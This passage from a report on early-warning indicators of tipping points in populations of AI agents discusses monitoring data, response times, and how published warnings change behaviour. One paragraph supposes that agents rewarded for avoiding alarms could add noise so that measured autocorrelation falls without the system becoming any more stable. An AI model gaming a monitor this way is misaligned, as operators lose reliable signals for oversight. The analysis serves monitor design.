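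This loss more than triples the data a monitor needs. With a baseline known precisely from a long history, it needs only about 53 recovery times to detect a rise from 0.90 to 0.95. After an update, it needs two new windows of 95 recovery times each. The delay is minor if recovery takes a second, but if recovery takes a day and the operator updates the model every month, no version lasts long enough to fill even one window.

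Changing membership has a similar effect. If newcomers replace existing agents at rate u and arrive with the population's usual mix of opinions, deviations fade at rate r + u instead of r. Faster turnover therefore lowers the autocorrelation, and slower turnover raises it, even if the agents influence one another as before.

Reid and colleagues recommend recalibrating evaluations regularly as the environment changes, but frequent recalibration of a stability monitor could absorb a slow loss of stability into each new baseline. A deliberate disturbance would measure recovery after an update more quickly. Two pushes, each ten times the size of the natural fluctuations, would give roughly the precision of a window of 95 recovery times in about six. Using a copy of the population would be safer, since a push that large could tip the real one.

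### Agent logs and market audit trails

Financial regulators already require firms to record much of this data. In 2012, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail to link the records of each share or option order from creation to execution or cancellation, across brokers and exchanges. The European Union's MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018, required high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time. Firms also had to report which algorithm was responsible for a trading decision.

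Some proposals for agents look similar at first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record of one agent's request to another, with a timestamp, both agents' identities, the outcome and a link to the task that led to the request. It has no field for the model version, and it specifies the timestamp's format but not the clock's accuracy.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log much more, including tool use, outputs and rejected plans. It makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping records coherent across organisations. When agents interact on the open internet, there may be no such operator.

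In practice, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity*, only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys (credentials that let software use a service). Agents that share a key may look like a single agent in the logs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says that logs often don't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, and proposes credentials that identify both.

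Standards for identifying and auditing AI agents are at an early stage. The US standards institute, NIST (2026), asked for comments on the subject in February 2026. Its planned demonstration will focus on agents inside a single enterprise, where the organisation already has control and visibility, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. In December, Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) described identification as a recurring challenge at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

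Complete logs also create a privacy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that they may contain personal data and whole tasks, which makes them attractive to attackers. Early warning indicators could use much less data, such as how many agents of each model version choose each option per minute. Organisations could share those totals without sharing messages. However, Reid and colleagues say the infrastructure for population-level monitoring in open environments does not yet exist. A single company's agents, or a marketplace with one operator, would be a more realistic place to start.

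Better records would not guarantee useful warnings. Stock markets have had detailed price records for decades, and autocorrelation still gave no reliable warning of crashes.

### Would there be time to act?

Suppose that recovery takes one second, the monitor already has a baseline window, and conditions then move steadily towards a fold. The monitor detects the change in a window centred on the moment when a quarter of the distance remains. The time left when that window ends depends on how long the whole approach takes:

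| Length of the approach | Time left, ordinary 5% test | Time left, one false alarm a day across 1,000 streams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.7 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 hour | 13 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 1.5 minutes | None |
| 3 minutes | None | None |

An engineer on call might be able to respond in 11 minutes, but only an automatic system could respond in a minute and a half. The ordinary test would also raise far too many false alarms for an automatic shutdown of a thousand streams. An update that moves the population past its tipping point in a single step leaves no time to respond.

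Noise shortens these times further. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated its effect in their 2023 preprint, using a simulated Atlantic circulation that took 110 years to reach its threshold. A 50-year window could detect the rise in variance from about 47 years before the threshold. But in the last 16 years, the average time for noise to tip the circulation was shorter than the window, which left a useful warning period of about 31 years. Noise could also shorten the warning in small populations of agents, because chance meetings can overturn a convention before it reaches its tipping point.

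Lohmann cautions that the delay between a system passing a threshold and collapsing can be essentially unpredictable, so an operator shouldn't count on it for extra time.

At Peter Lake, the enrichment ended about ten days after the autocorrelation gap rose sharply. For agents, Reid and colleagues suggest limits on the rate of actions, cooling-off periods before transactions take effect, and circuit breakers like those that halt trading in financial markets. These measures could work within one platform, but no organisation has assembled the agreements needed to halt agents across many platforms.

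Slowing the agents down could give people more time, but only if it also slows the approach to the tipping point. Suppose the operator makes every agent in the table's ten-minute approach act at a tenth of its normal speed. If the agents' own activity drives the change, the approach takes 100 minutes and the time left grows from a minute and a half to about 16 minutes. If the pressure comes from outside, such as new committed agents joining at a fixed rate, the approach still takes ten minutes. The population then passes through only 60 recovery times instead of 600, and the warning comes too late.

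## What happens when agents can see the warning?

Unlike algae, traders, depositors and AI agents can read an early warning, and their response changes the system it describes. This effect is called reflexivity. A self-defeating warning prompts action that prevents the transition. For example, *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then seems to have been wrong. A self-fulfilling warning helps to cause what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to a borrower it expects to default, which makes default more likely.

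### A response that changes the recovery rate

Suppose that people who see a warning start to push the system back towards equilibrium, for example by buying whenever a price dips. If their push is k times the deviation, the recovery rate rises from r to r + k. If they sell whenever the price dips, it becomes r − k. With r = 0.2 when the warning appears, the linear formulas give:

| Response to the warning | New recovery rate | Autocorrelation (D = 1) | Variance, relative to the first row |
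|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Stabilising, k = 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.2 |
| Destabilising, k = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Destabilising, k = 0.3 | −0.1 | Deviations grow | – |

The stabilising response erases the signal, but the underlying problem may still be getting worse. If r later falls to −0.3, the system would collapse without the response, yet the combined rate is still 0.5 and the autocorrelation only 0.61. The system will then fail if people run out of money or lose interest and stop responding. Moving the control parameter back is safer because it raises r itself, as the researchers presumably did when they halted the lake bloom.

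In the last row, k exceeds r, so reactions to the warning make the equilibrium unstable. Deviations double about every seven time units, although the system would have recovered from small disturbances if nobody had reacted.

Both kinds of response distort the warning's track record. Take 1,000 monitored windows, of which 100 precede a transition, and an alarm that detects 80 per cent of transitions and has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It sounds 125 times:

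| What people do | Alarms followed by a transition | Share of alarms that look right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 64% |
| Prevent 60 of the transitions | 20 | 16% |
| Cause 20 collapses after false alarms | 100 | 80% |

A warning looks much less accurate than it is when it helps agents prevent a transition, and more accurate than it is when it helps cause one. For this reason, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates the need for accuracy from the desire to steer an outcome. To measure accuracy, researchers need comparable cases in which nobody acts on the warning.

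### Why the old record stops being a guide

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that economists cannot use relationships estimated under one economic policy to predict what another would do. These relationships depend on people's decisions, which depend on their expectations, and a new policy changes those expectations.

In one of Lucas's examples, consumers judge whether a change in income will last. The best forecast gives the latest income 62 per cent of the weight if lasting and temporary shocks to income have equal variance, but 27 per cent if the lasting shocks have only a tenth of the variance of the temporary ones. A government that started paying one-off rebates would make temporary shocks more common, so its old estimate of how much people spend from extra income would be too high.

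An alarm threshold could fail in the same way once people know about the alarm. More data from before the alarm was published would not help, because the old threshold may have been correct at the time. Lucas's argument assumes that people adapt sensibly to new conditions. He expected them to adapt slowly in most cases, which would leave short-term forecasts fairly accurate.

A natural remedy is to keep re-estimating the forecast, and Perdomo and colleagues worked out when the estimates converge. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability q that a system will collapse, and the response to the forecast makes the true probability 0.9 − 0.5q. If the forecast is 90 per cent, the true probability is 45 per cent. The forecaster then lowers q to 45 per cent, which prompts less action, and the true probability rises to 67.5 per cent. The revisions converge on 60 per cent, where the forecast is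 correct given the response it provokes. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable.

When accuracy is measured by squared error, repeatedly revised forecasts are guaranteed to converge if a 10-point change in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than 10 points, and smaller changes move it by proportionally less. They may not converge if the outcome responds more strongly. For example, if people avert every collapse forecast at 50 per cent or more but no collapse forecast below that, the forecaster alternates between 0 and 100 per cent forever.

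Repeated revision can converge on a forecast that makes collapse more likely. Suppose the true probability of collapse is 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is the published forecast. A forecaster who starts at 10 per cent revises to 18, then 24, and eventually to 50 per cent. The forecast is then perfectly calibrated, but collapses are five times as common as they would be if the forecaster had published zero. A good record therefore doesn't show that publishing the forecast was harmless. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can even converge on the forecast with the largest expected error, as it does here, where the average squared error is 0.25 at 50 per cent and 0.10 at zero.

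These results assume that the same forecast always provokes the same response. The convergence guarantee also requires outcomes to change smoothly with the forecast. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the framework assumes this smoothness instead of modeling what people want. Both assumptions are doubtful near a tipping point. A slightly higher forecast might be enough to start a run on a bank, and depositors who have lived through two false alarms may ignore the third.

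### Prices that anticipate a rescue

An indicator can also become uninformative because people expect someone to act on it. Bernanke and Woodford (1997) considered this problem in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, using a central bank that sets policy strictly to keep private inflation forecasts on target. They found that typically no rational expectations equilibrium exists, meaning that no set of beliefs would prove correct under the policy it led to. Roughly, forecasters who trust the bank to correct every problem will always forecast the target, so the bank learns nothing about what to correct. Looser forecast-based rules can allow many equilibria. Bernanke and Woodford conclude that the bank ultimately needs its own model of the economy.

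*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses the same difficulty for share prices. Suppose a rescue adds 3 to the value of a bank, and the regulator wants to rescue only banks worth less than 5. If traders expect the rescue, a bank worth 4 trades at 7, the same price as a healthy bank worth 7, so the regulator needs its own information to tell them apart. An estimate that is always less than 1.5 away from the true value is enough, because the two banks' values differ by 3. Bond and colleagues find that with less precise information, the regulator may intervene too often or too rarely.

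Bond and colleagues assume that traders collectively know the bank's condition exactly and that intervention raises the share price. If intervention lowers the price, as a forced sale of assets can, weak banks trade even lower and the ambiguity disappears. When traders expect rescues, calm prices are weak evidence of stability. Bond and colleagues suggest that regulators track several securities, disclose their own information, or create a market for securities that pay out if regulators intervene.

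### When everyone watches the same signal

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study people who want their actions to match the true state of the world and also to match one another's. Each person has a private estimate and sees a public one. If c is the weight they put on matching others, and p is the precision of the public signal divided by that of the private one (precision is one over the variance of the error), then

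weight given to the public signal = p/(p + 1 − c)

Someone who cared only about the truth would give it p/(p + 1). With c = 0.8:

| Relative precision of public signal, p | Weight if only the truth mattered | Actual weight | Average squared error, relative to no public signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.12 | 11% | 38% | 1.56 |
| 0.6 | 38% | 75% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 0.72 |

Each person relies on a weak public signal partly because they expect others to. This is individually rational, but it makes decisions worse because an error in the signal misleads everyone at once.

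Svensson replied in *The Social Value of Public Information* that the model favours transparency except in very special circumstances, since a public signal as precise as people's private information always helps. The last row shows the same result. But a generic indicator that barely beats chance on field records could easily be one of the exceptions if the people watching it are otherwise well informed.

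Morris and Shin also assume that matching others has no value to society. In an evacuation or an agreed slowdown, coordination is the purpose of the warning, so a public signal would be worth more. The overreaction is a more general result. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, find that a motive to match others makes people more sensitive to public information and increases economy-wide fluctuations.

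This theory is not evidence of how depositors actually respond to a published warning, and bank history is hard to interpret. In September 2007, depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock after news broke that it had sought emergency support from the Bank of England. But the bank was already short of funding, so the run does not show that the news alone would have endangered a sound bank. In 2009, US regulators published stress tests of 19 large banks while the government stood ready to supply capital to those that fell short, so any calming effect could have come from the money as much as from the disclosure. A convincing test would compare similar banks with and without a published warning, with the same support available to both groups.

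### Forests whose users respond to scarcity

Ecologists have studied reflexivity in models that couple an environment to the people who use it. In 2016 Bauch and colleagues modelled old-growth forest in Oregon whose users value it more as it becomes scarcer. Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand (2024), in *Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models*, report that the forest's warning signals were weaker than in the same model without the human response. In the linear equation, the human response weakens the signals by adding to the recovery rate. If r falls from 1 to 0.1 and people always add k = 0.9, the combined rate falls only from 1.9 to 1.0, so the variance rises 1.9-fold instead of tenfold.

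The signals in the forest model were also ambiguous, because they could precede either a shift towards conservation or the collapse of both the forest and support for conserving it. In some cases people became complacent when the forest seemed safe and acted only when it was threatened, which kept it near the threshold indefinitely. An alarm could then correctly indicate low resilience for years without a transition following.

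Data on people may be more useful than data on the environment. In the few models where researchers compared the two, only social data, such as the share of conservationists or harvesters' average profits, gave reliable warnings. This makes sense if people's efforts are holding the environment steady, much as a heated house that loses its insulation can stay warm while its fuel bill rises.

Changes can go undetected in social data too. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a model in which harvesters who always show restraint gradually come to do so only while enough others do. Their behaviour stays the same, so the change can go unnoticed until a few defections set off mass defection. These findings come from models. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals* (2023) cautions that financial systems may be harder to predict because their participants are also trying to predict them.

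### When the observers are AI agents

None of the experiments on AI populations discussed so far showed agents an indicator of their own population's stability. De Marzo and colleagues came closest, because the opinions their agents saw amounted to a live public count. Without that count, the agents could not have influenced one another, and the population could not have had two stable states. So publishing a count of converts as a warning could create the tipping point it is meant to detect.

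Agents could also learn to keep an indicator low without making the system more stable. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who change the features a bank's model uses, such as their number of open credit lines, without becoming more likely to repay. AI agents rewarded for avoiding alarms might do something similar. If they added random variation to their activity, with the same variance as the real fluctuations, a measured autocorrelation of 0.90 would fall to 0.45, but the system would still recover as slowly as before. The variance would double, so a monitor that tracked both indicators could detect the change, unless the agents had learned to manage both. Manipulating an indicator in this way would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) relates the law to performative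 prediction but distinguishes the two.

Agents might also react in unison. Suppose each of 1,000 trading agents has a 5 per cent chance of selling by mistake on any day. If their mistakes are independent, about 50 sell on a typical day, and almost never more than 100. If they all follow one indicator with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, all 1,000 sell on one day in 20. Hiding the indicator may not prevent this if the agents are copies of one model and interpret the same news in the same way.

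Even a helpful response can be too strong. If 1,000 agents each try to correct 0.3 per cent of a deviation in the same round, together they correct 300 per cent of it. The deviation changes sign and doubles in size, and it doubles again in the next round. The formula r + k does not include this overshoot because it applies to people who respond continuously and without delay. In some models of lake pollution, rapid social change similarly produces oscillations and eventually a polluted lake, although in a related model it damps the oscillations.

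### Secret, delayed or public?

| Disclosure | Who can act in time | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | The operator | No mass reaction to the indicator itself | Outsiders cannot check it or protect themselves |
| Delayed | The operator | Outsiders can check its record | Agents can still learn how the operator responds |
| Public | Everyone | Many agents can help at once | Errors reach everyone, and agents can game it |

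The indicator is hard to keep secret if the operator acts on it. When agents notice that their transaction limits tighten before every announced problem, they can treat tighter limits as the warning. They may then anticipate the intervention, as the traders do in Bond and colleagues' model.

Delay also gives the operator time to correct errors. Morris and Shin report that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly figures was making financial markets too volatile. If agents interact every few seconds, a one-day delay would usually keep them from reacting to a live alarm while still letting researchers check the results regularly.

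The operator can also disclose only some information. Bond and Goldstein conclude in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* that a government should limit its transparency in some respects, although they and Prescott had earlier found that disclosing its own information can help a regulator learn from prices. On a platform with one operator, a reasonable starting point would be to keep the live indicator private and publish every alarm, action and outcome after a delay. A live public warning makes more sense when each agent's safest response, such as borrowing less, also steadies the system, and is much riskier when each agent gains by being the first to sell.

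Researchers could use simulated populations to test how seeing a warning indicator affects the risk of collapse. Some runs would show agents the true indicator, some would show them one replayed from an unrelated run, and others would show them nothing. If the replayed indicator led to more collapses than no indicator, the agents' reaction to warnings would be harmful. If the true indicator led to fewer collapses than the replayed one, the agents would be getting useful information from it.
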